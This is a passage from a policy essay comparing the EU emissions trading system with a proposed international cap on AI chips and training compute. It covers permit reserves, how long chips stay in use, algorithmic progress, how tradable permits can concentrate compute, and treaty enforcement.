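Adjusting grants to output would help growing companies, but it would also subsidise the activity that the cap is supposed to limit. That may suit Bornstein and Bedi, who fear that AI companies would otherwise move abroad. Auctions seem a better choice for a government that wants less computation for safety reasons.

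A reserve like the EU's could withhold new permits when companies hold many unused ones. A growing surplus might mean that better algorithms had reduced the need for chips, which would be a good reason to tighten the cap. But the EU's reserve also releases allowances when few unused ones remain. In a race to build more powerful AI, companies would use all their permits, and the reserve would release more when restraint was most important. A compute reserve should therefore probably withhold permits without releasing them automatically. It would also have to respond faster, because the EU reserve's response can be delayed by 20 months, and algorithms would improve about sixfold in that time at the estimated rate.

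### Where the comparison fails

An operator can use an allowance only once, but a chip keeps working for years. If the EU stopped issuing allowances, companies would eventually run out and have to stop emitting, whereas companies could keep using the AI chips they had after governments stopped all production. Suppose countries own 10 million chips and limit production to 40 million in the first year and 160 million in the second. If they then ban production, they still have up to 210 million chips. A cap on production must therefore come with controls on existing chips. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

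Ordinary computers also make the count harder. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that Plan A might extend permits to consumer chips, or require manufacturers to redesign them, if production seemed likely to roughly double.

Better algorithms let companies build more capable AI with the same number of chips, so they loosen a compute cap much as international credits loosened the EU's cap. If chips increase fourfold in a year and algorithms improve threefold, companies can do as much as they could with 12 times as many chips and the old algorithms. The EU could count its credits, limit their number and ban the worst ones, but no authority can count algorithmic discoveries in the same way or take back one that has already spread.

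People disagree about whether to restrict research for this reason. In the comments on the *AI 2040* announcement, one critic argues that limits on large data centres will fail if researchers can publish an algorithm that makes modest hardware dangerous. Plan A tries to slow progress in algorithms but would make research findings public. Kokotajlo replies that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. One person who worked on the scenario would prefer to heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and thinks that in many cases this could gain 15 to 30 years. That estimate is informal and depends on whether progress in algorithms itself requires many chips.

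Trading permits is also more dangerous for compute than for emissions, because it can concentrate computing power in one company. Suppose 20 AI companies each have permits for 10^23 operations. None could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 with its own permits, but a company that bought all of them could perform twice the limit in one training run. A safety cap with tradable permits would therefore need a separate limit on each run, and perhaps on each company's total.

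Countries also have no equivalent of the European Commission or the Court of Justice above them. When Poland challenged its cap, the dispute lasted for years, but it stayed in court and the market kept operating. The draft treaty provides for inspections, a dispute procedure and sanctions, and if these fail, countries may act to disrupt a dangerous project. Under Plan A, the US and China can destroy each other's data centres if the agreement breaks down. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no clear procedure for settling disagreements before that point. The EU's fine for missing allowances is much milder, and governments can apply it routinely.

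The EU could also start with a cap that was too loose and remove much of the excess later. But if a compute cap is too loose and a company trains a dangerous model, lowering the next year's cap will not remove the model. Scher and colleagues therefore set their first limit below the level at which they expect danger, even though this bans some useful and probably harmless models.
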